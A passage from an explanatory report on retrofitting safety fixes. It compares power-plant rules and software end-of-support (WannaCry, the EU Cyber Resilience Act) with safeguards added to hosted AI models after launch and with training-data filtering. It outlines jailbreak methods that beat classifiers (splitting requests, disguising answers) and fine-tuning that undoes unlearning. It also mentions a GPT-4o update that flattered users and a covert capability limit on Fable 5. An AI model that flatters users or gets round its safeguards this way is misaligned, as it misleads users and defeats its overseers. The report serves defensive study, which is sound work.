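The studies that Stavins reviews mostly support this prediction. Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue found that environmental regulation raised the age of power plants by more than 22% between 1969 and 1983. Becker and Henderson found that New Source Review reduced the number of new plants and kept old ones operating, using data on several industries from 1963 to 1992. Stanton found that electricity companies also used their old plants more, because new coal plants had to run costly equipment to remove sulphur dioxide.

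The evidence that pollution itself got worse is more mixed. Maloney and Brady concluded that delayed closures had harmed the environment, but Nelson and colleagues mostly found no significant link between a plant's age and its emissions. For cars, Gruenspecht estimated that strict 1981 standards for new models depressed sales and raised carbon monoxide emissions by about 1% over the first four years. By 1990 those emissions were 4.5% lower than they would have been without the standards. The increase was temporary because cars wear out fairly quickly. Stavins expects such increases to last longer for long-lived equipment, especially where newer versions are much cleaner.

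New Source Review could also discourage owners from making existing plants more efficient. A more efficient plant is cheaper to run, so its owner will probably run it more and must then project higher emissions. That projection can bring the plant under the rules for new sources, even if total pollution in the region would fall because dirtier plants nearby would run less.

One argument for treating old plants leniently is that their owners invested under the rules of the time, and it seems unfair to change those rules partway through a plant's life. Another is that controlling pollution at a new plant is often cheaper than retrofitting an old one. Stavins accepts both arguments as reasonable but points out that exempting old plants is hardly fair to newcomers, who must compete with them. The exemptions also suit established companies, which benefit from keeping competitors out, and politicians,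 who can impose the costs on factories not yet built.

Stavins suggests a cap on total emissions, with permits that companies can trade, like the system the US introduced for sulphur dioxide in 1990. The owner of an old plant can then retrofit it, close it or buy permits from a company that can cut pollution more cheaply. All three options cost money, so a dirty plant is no longer cheaper to run just because it is old.

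## What do software makers owe users of products they no longer support?

Most software makers fix security flaws in a product for a set number of years and then stop. The product still works, so many people keep using it. It can become more dangerous with age because people keep finding flaws in it.

### How support ends

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker break into a computer or damage it, and a patch is new code that corrects the flaw. The support period is the time during which the maker commits to providing patches. When it ends, ordinary users stop receiving them. Some makers then sell extended support to customers who need more time to move to a newer version. Occasionally, a maker releases an emergency patch, free to everyone, for a product it no longer supports.

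The owner of a power station can hire engineers to retrofit it, but the owner of a Windows PC can't do much of the equivalent work because Microsoft does not publish the source code, the instructions its programmers wrote. Once Microsoft stops issuing patches, the PC's owner can upgrade, pay for extended support, disconnect the machine from the network or accept the risk.

### WannaCry

On 14 March 2017 Microsoft patched flaws in SMBv1, an old Windows file-sharing protocol, in every supported version of Windows. Windows XP, Windows 8 and Windows Server 2003 were out of ordinary support, and Microsoft supplied fixes for them only to customers who paid for "custom support".

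A month later, a group called the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, a ready-made method of attacking the same flaws. On Friday 12 May, criminals used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded a ransom. WannaCry was also a worm, able to copy itself from one vulnerable computer to the next, and it reached more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries.

The same day, Microsoft took the "highly unusual step" of offering the patch for the three older versions to everyone, according to its *Customer Guidance for WannaCrypt attacks* (2017). That evening a security researcher activated a "kill switch" in WannaCry, which stopped it from locking any more computers.

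WannaCry badly affected England's National Health Service (NHS), though the NHS was not a specific target. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) found that the attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. WannaCry locked computers at 34 of them, and the other 46 were disrupted for other reasons, such as shutting down their own systems as a precaution. It also infected 595 GP practices. Five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere, and NHS England estimated that about 19,000 appointments were lost. NHS organisations reported no cases of harm to patients.

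Most of the infected NHS devices in England ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, but nobody had installed the March patch on them. Only about 5% of the NHS's computers and medical equipment there ran Windows XP. The emergency patch for XP therefore could not have prevented most of these infections, even if Microsoft had released it in March.

NHS Digital, which ran the health service's national IT systems, had sent alerts on 17 March and 28 April asking trusts to install the patch. It had no power to make them do so, and the Department of Health had no formal way to check whether they had. Before the attack, NHS Digital had assessed cyber security at 88 trusts, and none passed.

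Some equipment, such as MRI scanners, was hard to patch because it could have Windows XP built in, and hospitals relied on suppliers to update it. The National Audit Office heard that this support was often poor. A hospital could still protect a scanner by isolating it from the rest of the network, though staff might then have to transfer results by hand. Managing firewalls properly would also have kept WannaCry out, even if a trust had not patched its computers. HSE asks plant owners to look for partial measures like these when a full upgrade is not reasonably practicable.

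### Issuing a patch and installing it

Two years later Microsoft faced a similar threat and acted sooner. On 14 May 2019 it released fixes for BlueKeep, a flaw in the Windows feature that lets people operate a computer remotely, which a worm could also have used. Microsoft's *Prevent a worm by updating Remote Desktop Services (CVE-2019-0708)* (2019) announced free patches for Windows XP and Server 2003 before the company had seen any attack, but still advised users of those versions to upgrade.

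Microsoft's *A Reminder to Update Your Systems to Prevent a Worm* (2019) cites reports that nearly a million computers connected directly to the internet were still vulnerable two weeks after the patch came out. More were probably at risk inside company networks. No worm had appeared by then, but one still could, since WannaCry struck 59 days after the release of the patch for the flaw it exploited.

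Even after a major attack, some computers are not patched quickly. By the evening of Sunday 14 May 2017, two days after WannaCry struck and two months after the patch was released, 44% of GP practices in England had installed it.

Low uptake reduces the benefit a maker can claim for a patch. Suppose a patch would prevent £10 million of harm if everyone installed it. If 44% of users install it, and all users face the same risk, it prevents about £4.4 million. The figure could be lower if people who ignore updates are careless in other ways too. It could be higher if the patch protects against a worm, because patched computers can't spread the worm to others.

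Automatic updates help a great deal. Microsoft noted in both warnings that customers using a supported version with automatic updates switched on were already protected. But a hospital or factory may have good reason to test an update before installing it, since a faulty one could interrupt its work. The maker of a hosted service avoids most of this problem by updating its own servers.

### The end of Windows 10

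Microsoft ended ordinary support for Windows 10 on 14 October 2025. It offers Extended Security Updates, which fix serious security flaws but add no features and come with little technical support.

*When to use Windows 10 Extended Security Updates* (Leznek, 2024) gives Microsoft's standard price for businesses as $61 per device for the first year, doubling each year for at most three years. A company that stays for all three years pays a total of $427 per device. One that joins late must also pay for the years it missed. Leznek, writing for Microsoft, called the updates a "temporary bridge" to Windows 11.

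Consumers get much easier terms. According to Microsoft's *Windows 10 Consumer Extended Security Updates (ESU)*, they can enrol free if they sync their PC settings through a Microsoft account. Otherwise, they can pay $30 or redeem 1,000 Microsoft Rewards points. One licence covers up to ten devices. Novyny.live's *Microsoft extends free Windows 10 security updates until 2026* reported that Microsoft dropped the syncing condition in the European Economic Area after criticism from consumer groups.

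Microsoft's consumer scheme for Windows 10 security updates was due to end in October 2026 but now runs until 12 October 2027. Microsoft added the extra year in June by editing its support page, without a formal announcement, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft extends free Windows 10 security updates for a second year*.

*Windows 10 still powers 1 in 6 PCs* (Hale, 2026) reports that 16.9% of Windows PCs still ran Windows 10 in July 2026, and that they had on average about three times as many known vulnerabilities as Windows 11 devices. Some of these PCs were still receiving extended updates, but those that weren't were much more exposed. *Microsoft Moved the Windows 10 Deadline in a Footnote* (Bissett, 2026) points out that Windows 10 PCs without extended support received none of the 966 fixes Microsoft released in September 2026, its largest monthly batch.

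Microsoft charges businesses more every year for an old version of Windows, whereas the American pollution rules favoured old power stations. The rising price seems to encourage upgrades. *Users are finally switching over to Windows 11* (Hale, 2026) reported in October 2026, as the second year's higher price approached, that the rising cost was the main reason people were upgrading.

### Do emergency patches reward the wrong people?

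Free emergency patches weaken this pressure to pay or upgrade. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 Windows 10 PCs. One pays $427,000 for three years of extended updates and the other pays nothing. If Microsoft then gives everyone a free patch whenever a dangerous worm appears, the second company gets some of the protection that the first paid for. Next time, the first company may decide not to pay either. A company that bought new computers early might also regret it.

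The reward for refusing to pay is fairly small, though. An emergency patch usually deals with one urgent threat, which leaves the company exposed to every other flaw that Microsoft has fixed since support ended. The company also depends on Microsoft to issue the next patch in time, and in 2017 most XP users got theirs only after the attack had begun.

The main reason to issue patches anyway is that an unpatched computer endangers other people. A single vulnerable machine connected to the internet can give attackers a way into a whole company network, as Microsoft warned during the BlueKeep episode. The company said it made its 2017 decision to protect its "customer ecosystem overall". Directions on Microsoft (2025), an analyst firm, argued that unsupported Windows 10 PCs would make Windows as a whole less secure. Withholding patches to punish careless owners can therefore harm people who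 keep their own computers up to date.

This reply is strongest for worms and weaker for a flaw that mostly harms the computer's owner. It also depends on how much work the patch requires. Microsoft already had an XP patch for its paying customers in 2017, so giving it to everyone required little extra work. Under an ALARP test, Microsoft could hardly have argued that this work was grossly disproportionate to the risk. A maker that had to write and test a new patch for a product with few remaining users would have a better case for refusing.

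Microsoft's approach in 2019 also looks better than its approach in 2017. Releasing the patch before an attack gives everyone time to install it, and doesn't reward people who delay upgrading any more than releasing it afterwards does.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) makes much of this a legal duty rather than a commercial choice. It applies to "products with digital elements", which include most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Manufacturers must set a support period that reflects how long people are likely to use the product. The minimum is five years, unless the expected period of use is shorter. The Act's introduction lists operating systems and routers among the products that often need longer support.

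The manufacturer must tell buyers the month and year when support ends. Until then, it must deal with vulnerabilities without delay and normally provide security updates free. Where technically feasible, it must provide these separately from updates that change the product's features, so that users can stay secure without accepting those changes. Each security update must remain available for at least ten years after its release, or until support ends if that is later. If the manufacturer learns during the support period that a product does not meet the Act's security requirements, it must correct the product, or withdraw or recall it as appropriate.

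A software maker may limit its fixes to the latest version if users of older versions can upgrade for free, without paying to adapt their hardware or other software. That condition would matter for an upgrade like Windows 10 to Windows 11, because some older PCs do not meet the new version's hardware requirements. Even if the new software were free, the maker would still have to provide fixes for those PCs during the support period.

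The Act does not require manufacturers to support products indefinitely. Once the support period ends, it encourages them to consider giving the source code to another company that will maintain the product, or publishing the code so that users or volunteers could write their own patches. Whether a manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a missing update depends mainly on liability law.

Open-source software, which anyone may use, change and share, faces lighter rules, but a company that makes money from it can still have the full duties of a manufacturer. An "open-source steward", such as a foundation that gives sustained support to software intended for commercial use, has fewer duties.

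| | Manufacturer | Open-source steward |
|---|---|---|
| Support period | Usually at least five years | None |
| Vulnerabilities | Fix them without delay | Have a policy that encourages developers to fix them |
| Flaws that attackers are using | Report within 24 hours of learning of them | Report if involved in the software's development |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | None |

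The lighter duties make sense for organisations that often earn nothing from the software and can't control who uses it. But it is unclear which organisations should have these duties. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* criticises the Commission for not exempting organisations that give only incidental support in the guidance it adopted in July 2026. That guidance is not legally binding, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), but regulators are likely to consult it, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

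As of December 2026, most of the Act does not yet apply. Since 11 September, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, including those affecting products already on the market. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and more detail within 72 hours. Rules for the bodies that assess products took effect in June. The support-period rules, the duty to fix vulnerabilities and the article on stewards apply from 11 December 2027.

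Products that reach the market before that date will be exempt from everything except the reporting duty, unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards. A manufacturer will have to tell the authorities if criminals are exploiting an old product, but the EU's Act will not require it to supply a patch. The US Clean Air Act gave old power stations a similar exemption.

### Patching code and changing a model

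A software patch corrects an identified fault. Before WannaCry, Microsoft could find the specific flaws in its file-sharing code, fix them and send the fix to every supported copy. An AI model's unwanted behaviour usually can't be corrected this way, because it arises from many weights acting together and the developer may not know which of them matter.

To fix unwanted behaviour in a model, the developer can train it further or add a classifier to screen its inputs or outputs, but then has to test whether the behaviour has stopped and whether anything else has changed. A software patch can also cause new problems, but the effects of changing a model's weights are harder to confine, as OpenAI found when an update to GPT-4o made it flatter users.

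Even with ordinary software, makers cannot add some safeguards after release. The BlueKeep vulnerability did not affect Windows 8 or Windows 10, and Microsoft credited its investment in security. That investment often involves major design changes that Microsoft cannot transfer to earlier versions. It could patch the flaw in those versions, but users who wanted the stronger design had to upgrade. Users of old open-weight models are often in much the same position.

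## Which safeguards can be added to a hosted model after launch?

The developer of a hosted model can add most kinds of safeguard after launch. It can screen requests and answers, check who is using the model, limit what the model can do, or put extra instructions in front of each request without changing the weights. It can also make small changes to the weights, though these need more testing. The developer can therefore rarely argue that a retrofit is technically impossible. The largest drawback is often that a new safeguard blocks some harmless requests.

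### Classifiers

A jailbreak is a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. The most dangerous kind is a universal jailbreak, which works on most questions in a field. An untrained person who wants to build a weapon needs reliable answers at every step, so a jailbreak that works only once or twice is much less useful to them.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, trains classifiers to stop universal jailbreaks. Anthropic first writes a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects in ordinary English. For chemical weapons, the list permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids helping someone purify restricted chemicals. A language model then writes example requests and answers of both kinds. Anthropic translates, rewords and disguises these examples to add variety, then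 trains the classifiers on the results. To cover a new danger, it can edit the list, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without changing the main model.

One classifier reads the request. Another reads the answer as the model writes it and estimates, after every token, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer.

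Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to extract answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One attempt seemed to succeed, but only because a fault in the surrounding software let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. Developers therefore need to test the whole system as well as the classifier.

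The prototype refused too many harmless requests for everyday use. Anthropic then trained more practical classifiers to block help with chemical weapons and tested them with automated attacks. The model refused 14% of these attacks without the classifiers and more than 95% with them. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more computing power. The 3,000 hours of human attacks tested the prototype, not this version.

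### What the early classifiers missed

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses that Anthropic found in further testing. Attackers could scatter a forbidden request among harmless material so that the input classifier did not recognise it. They could also get the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that could not see the question.

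Anthropic replaced the separate classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the question. This closed much of the gap but cost 50% more to run, so Anthropic then put a cheaper check in front. In the latest version, this check is a probe, a very simple classifier that adds almost no cost because it uses numbers the main model already computes as it writes. The probe passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a full classifier, and the system combines both scores to decide whether to block.

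Testers attacked four designs. In the table, a vulnerability is an attack that got useful answers to more than five of eight weapons questions. The first row shows a later version of the 2025 design.

| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Vulnerabilities found | Share of real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
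| One classifier for question and answer together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 28 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, classifier if needed | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost has clearly fallen, but the evidence for better protection is weaker because testers found so few vulnerabilities. Even if the latest design were no better than the first, testers would find at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts about 12% of the time. The questions and rewards also changed between tests. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the latest design in about 1,700 hours of testing, but experts working outside the reward scheme found some for the third design, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

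Even a successful attack may make the model perform worse. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two of these disguises to a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. But the loss varied considerably, and attackers can look for disguises that do less damage.

### Updating a classifier after an attack

In 2024 researchers proposed "rapid response", in which a developer watches for new attacks and updates a filter after seeing a few examples of each. The developer doesn't try to build a filter that withstands every possible attack. The approach resembles software patching, and its value depends on how quickly the developer notices an attack.

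Anthropic had to add a safeguard to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, soon after launching the model. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around its existing safeguards that led it to identify flaws in software, and on 12 June the US government imposed export controls that caused Anthropic to suspend the model. On 30 June, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Users regained access on 1 July. The 99% figure covers only that technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would block others.

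The new classifier also blocked more harmless requests from people writing and debugging code. Anthropic said the technique had exposed only routine defensive work, and that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down. But if it was right, the retrofit removed very little risk and made the model less useful to programmers. An ALARP assessment would weigh that loss against the reduction in risk.

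Developers can also use an update to loosen a safeguard. Anthropic designed Fable 5's classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, and it can widen or narrow this "safety margin". At launch, the model blocked almost all questions about biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company spent several weeks consulting experts, rewriting the classifier's constitution and retraining the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests triggered the safeguard after the update.

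When a classifier blocks a request to Fable, a less capable Claude model answers instead. False alarms are less disruptive because the user still gets an answer, which may also make a developer more willing to switch on a broad classifier early and narrow it later. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the launch safeguards were triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. That could still be far more disruptive than blocking 0.05% of requests, the figure in the table, although a session can contain many requests and Fable's safeguards covered more subjects.

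### Account checks and usage monitoring

A classifier that looks at one conversation at a time can miss a dangerous project if the user divides it into harmless-looking steps or spreads it across several accounts. Developers can look for such patterns in their records of who used the model and how. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI models, says monitoring can detect unusual locations and suspicious sequences of requests, for example. A developer that learns of a new attack can also search stored conversations for earlier uses of it.

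A developer can close an account or limit its requests almost immediately. Identity checks take longer to add because the developer needs a reliable way to verify users. The June export controls on Fable 5 covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not verify nationality as people used the model. If it had already had a nationality check, it could have blocked only foreign nationals.

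Monitoring often finds misuse only after the user has received the answer. Human reviewers can judge ambiguous cases better than software, but they are slow and may have to read private conversations. Identity checks can also fail, because a criminal may use someone else's account or a verified scientist may misuse their own. The Frontier Model Forum suggests extra monitoring for users whose access has fewer safeguards, though it accepts that this may not suit those who handle classified information.

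### Limits on tools and features

Many models can now run programs, search the web and change files. A developer can remove a tool, require a person's approval before the model uses it, or limit how long the model works alone. The developer can also confine the model to a sandbox, an isolated environment with little or no access to other systems. None of these limits requires retraining, and they can contain the damage if the model behaves badly, whatever the user intended.

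Restricting a model's tools does little to stop it from providing harmful information. A model needs no tools to explain how to grow a pathogen, and a user who receives a dangerous program can run it on their own computer. Removing a tool also takes it away from legitimate users, unless the developer can tell them apart from people who misuse it.

Restrictions on particular uses can change quickly. Fable 5 launched with a hidden limit on its use for AI research, and researchers and developers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage". Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company reversed the policy one day after launch. Users who don't know about a limit can't plan around it, and may mistake the restricted performance for the best the model can do.

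### Changed instructions

Developers usually place a set of instructions, called a system prompt, before each conversation, and users may never see it. Changing the prompt takes minutes and costs little, so it is a natural first response to a new problem.

The available evidence suggests that a simple instruction achieves little. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) gave several small models the instruction "Generate safe responses". It reduced toxic language only marginally, and a similar instruction about fairness did little to reduce gender bias. A longer instruction might work better on a newer model that follows instructions more closely. But an instruction still relies on the same model that the attacker is trying to mislead, whereas a classifier provides a separate check.

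A developer can also prompt a second model to act as a classifier. The Frontier Model Forum describes this as relatively simple to set up, since it needs no training, but it costs more to run than a classifier trained for the task. It could protect users while the developer prepares a better safeguard, much as ONR expects nuclear operators to consider simple early measures before a full upgrade.

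### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone. Organisations that do beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos through a verification programme. For example, a hospital research group might use Mythos to help study a virus that Fable's safeguards would prevent Fable from discussing.

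Much of the protection can be separate from the weights. Anthropic can tighten the safeguards for one group of customers and relax them for another without training a second large model. It can also carry safeguards over to a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the September version, states that the company gave the model the same biology safeguards as Fable 5. It chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity because the new model was more capable.

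Some protection remains in the weights, because Anthropic also trains these models to decline dangerous requests. But a thief who copied the weights would get a model with nearly the abilities of Mythos, without Fable's classifiers or account checks. Those safeguards would also be missing if a developer published the weights of such a model.

### Learned prefixes

A learned prefix works somewhat like a system prompt, except that developers train it instead of writing it. A language model converts every token into a list of numbers before processing it. The prefix consists of extra lists placed before the user's request, which need not correspond to real words.

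Arif and colleagues call their version a "safety policy patch". It is 50 tokens long. The smallest Llama 2 model has about 7 billion weights and uses 4,096 numbers for each token, so its patch would contain 204,800 numbers, or about 0.003% of the model's size. The file would be less than half a megabyte.

Training the patch requires a safer model to imitate. The first stage adjusts the prefix until the old model's answers resemble the safer model's. The second stage uses pairs of answers, one from each model, to adjust the prefix so that the safer answer becomes more likely. Neither stage changes the old model's weights. Both stages are necessary because the first alone made little difference to safety and the second alone made the writing worse.

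In tests on models from the Llama, Aya and Vicuna families, the patch substantially reduced toxic language and brought gender bias close to the safer model's level, while the text stayed about as fluent. Arif and colleagues also report comparable gains in refusing harmful requests. However, the toxicity and bias tests used fixed sets of prompts, whereas an attacker can keep changing a prompt until it works. The results therefore provide less evidence about protection from determined misuse than Anthropic's tests with paid attackers do.

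A developer that already has a safer model can often move its users to it. A patch makes more sense when customers have built products around the old model and need time to switch. On a hosted service, the developer can put the prefix in front of every request. It could also send the prefix as a file to customers who run the model themselves, but they would have to install it, just as hospitals had to install the Windows patch to be protected from WannaCry.

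### Small changes to the weights

Some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model on their own data, for example to summarise conversations or write database queries. Fine-tuning can weaken the model's refusals, especially if a customer deliberately includes harmful examples. The developer then has many customised versions to repair and may not want to run safety training on each.

In *TRACE*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) train one patch for each base model and add it to the weights of every customised version. To simulate what customers might do, they fine-tune the base model a little on both harmful and ordinary examples. They then train the patch to restore the model's refusals without making it worse at ordinary tasks. They repeat these two steps, damaging the model a little more each time, so that the patch has to work on both slightly and badly damaged models.

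The method takes about half a second to apply to each customised version. Li and colleagues tested it on two models with 8 billion and 9 billion weights, after fine-tuning them on 100 to 1,000 harmful examples. The patch raised the share of harmful requests that the models responded to safely from between 2% and 18% to 100%. When the fine-tuning data mixed harmful examples with an ordinary task, the patched models responded safely to between 94% and 100% of harmful requests.

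Li and colleagues compared TRACE with six earlier methods. In the hardest case for the Llama model, the best of the six reached 23%, while TRACE reached 100%. On some of the mixed data, the earlier method SafeDelta did as well as TRACE or slightly better. The patched models' accuracy on summaries, database queries and mathematics stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the unpatched versions. None of these tasks comes close to a dangerous subject, so they don't test whether a patch makes the model refuse legitimate medical questions, for example.

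TRACE depends on the developer keeping control of the weights. Customers who reach the finished model only over a network cannot remove the patch.

Developers can also try unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a finished model. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a small amount of fine-tuning may bring the knowledge back. That is less of a problem on a hosted service that does not offer fine-tuning. Developers cannot filter hazardous material out of the training data after launch without training a new model.

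The table compares the measures that a developer can add late.

| Measure | Where it sits | Can a developer add it late? | Is retraining needed? | Does it reach copies outside the developer's control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | Software around the model | Yes, often within weeks | Only of the classifier | Only if the user installs them |
| Probe | Software that reads the model's internal calculations | Yes | Only of the probe, usually again for each model version | Only if the user installs it |
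| Account checks and monitoring | The developer's accounts and records | Yes, but identity checks need preparation | No | No |
| Limits on tools and features | Software around the model | Yes, quickly | No | Only if the user adopts them |
| Changed system instructions | Text before each conversation | Yes, almost at once | No | Only if the user adopts them |
| Learned prefix | Numbers before each request | Yes, if a safer model exists to imitate | Only of the prefix | Only if the user installs it |
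| Small weight update | Inside the weights | Yes, after testing | Yes, but much less than for a new model | Only if the user installs it |

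## Which safeguards have to be built in during training?

A developer can train a finished model to withhold dangerous knowledge, but removing that knowledge is much harder. The most durable approach is to filter it out of the training data, which has to happen before training starts and so can't be applied to a model already in use.

### Why learned knowledge is hard to remove

Pretraining spreads a model's knowledge across many weights that it also uses for other subjects, so a developer can't delete a fact by finding the one place it is stored. Later training mostly brings out abilities the model already has, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026).

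To restore suppressed knowledge, an attacker only has to reverse a fairly small change. If the model never learned the subject, the attacker has to teach the subject to the model and needs suitable texts to do so.

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a common unlearning method, trains a model further to change the numbers it computes as it processes text. The training pushes these numbers towards a random pattern when the text concerns the unwanted subject, and keeps them close to their original values for other text. Another method, circuit breaking, also scrambles the model's processing of harmful text.

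Tamper-resistant training tries to make such changes last. In one version, the developer simulates attempts to restore the knowledge and trains the model so that these attempts make little progress.

Researchers who design these defences often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. Results are much worse when others do the testing. Casper and colleagues found that the best defences lasted only several hundred steps of fine-tuning in such tests, and many failed within dozens. A step is one adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples. Defences that held out longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

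Later tests have had similar results. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that none of the well-known unlearning methods it examined could prevent relearning. Some newer methods do better in their designers' own tests. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), a model treated with an existing method answered 63% of hazardous-biology questions correctly after relearning from 60 examples. Adding the new method lowered this to 36%, compared with 25% for guessing. But an attack using 60 examples is very small, and outside testers have broken many defences that looked strong at first.

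Unlearning is more useful on a hosted model because the developer still controls the weights and can reapply the change with little compute whenever it or a customer fine-tunes the model. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) found that 200 steps of fine-tuning restored nearly all the suppressed knowledge, even with the paper's own method.

### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested whether filtering training data lasts longer. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. One model learned from unfiltered data and the others from data with biothreat-related material removed.

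The full filter had two stages. The first was a keyword search for terms that rarely appear outside discussions of the subject. *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's blog post about the project, reports that the search covered about 6,000 terms and more than 400 million documents. Over 90% of the documents contained too few of these terms to need further review. A small classifier judged the rest, so that a harmless article mentioning pathogens could stay in.

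The classifier used about 0.83% as much computing as training the model, and the whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword search had flagged, which was 8% to 9% of the total.

The team tested the models with questions about biology that is related to weapons work but not dangerous in itself. It first removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, because a model could score 46% on the original test by always picking the longest answer. When the models had to assess each possible answer separately, those trained on filtered data did no better than chance. They showed no apparent loss of general ability.

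The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on text about the missing subject. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the post-training defences could withstand. The filtered models also still lacked the knowledge after fine-tuning on unrelated text, whereas circuit breaking quickly stopped working. Many people fine-tune models for innocent reasons, and they could remove a safeguard like circuit breaking by accident.

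Models trained on filtered data still did well on the hazardous questions when the researchers supplied a scientific abstract containing the answer. A filtered model with a search tool could therefore use dangerous material it found online. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find such a text could also read it without the model's help. On a hosted service, this weakness could even be useful, because the developer could offer a filtered model to everyone and give only verified scientists access to a library of sensitive papers.

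O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not a large amount of training. Their attacks took about 17 hours on two chips. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such attack costs about $50 if the attacker already has suitable data.

That condition may be the real obstacle. The biology test and its training texts belong to a larger collection that cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. But O'Brien and colleagues say nobody yet understands well how the effort of collecting such data relates to an attack's success.

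### Where filtering has worked less well

Filtering can fail if the developer removes too little. For gpt-oss, OpenAI reused the filters from GPT-4o and cut several biology datasets by about half. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model still did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. Casper and colleagues count this as an ineffective filter and conclude that the details of the method matter. Half of a large collection may still be enough to learn from.

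Anthropic had modest success filtering text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data and training new models on the rest (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*). Accuracy on questions about these subjects fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over chance. Other abilities did not drop significantly.

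The same experiment showed how hard it is to choose a filter in advance. One classifier was the best at identifying harmful documents in a preliminary test, but when the team added it to the filter for real training data, the model's performance on the weapons questions rose slightly instead of falling.

Outsiders often can't tell how thoroughly a company has filtered its training data. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the large AI companies "are incredibly secretive" (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025). A buyer who reads that a developer filtered its data therefore has little idea how much protection the filtering provides.

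Filtering training data seems to work best at keeping a model from learning precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the data, such as laboratory techniques. It works less well against general tendencies such as writing abusive text, which a model can do without specialist knowledge. Some models trained on data without toxic text were even easier to trick into harmful behaviour.

Computer security is harder still, because defenders and attackers need many of the same skills. A model that can find a flaw in a program can help the program's owner fix it or a criminal exploit it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that broad restrictions could slow the spread of defensive tools.

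A developer can exclude the material most clearly intended for cyberattacks from the training data. The developer of the Beam model left out collections of attack code and malware source code, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), but still rated the model's ability to attack systems on its own as "competent but clearly bounded". Much of that ability may come from ordinary programming knowledge, which few developers would remove. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can separate the harmful skills from the useful ones.

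### Do newer methods last longer?

More precise filtering can help. Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents was equivalent to only about a thirtyfold reduction. Undoing the best version of token filtering took 13 times as much fine-tuning as undoing the unlearning method RMU.

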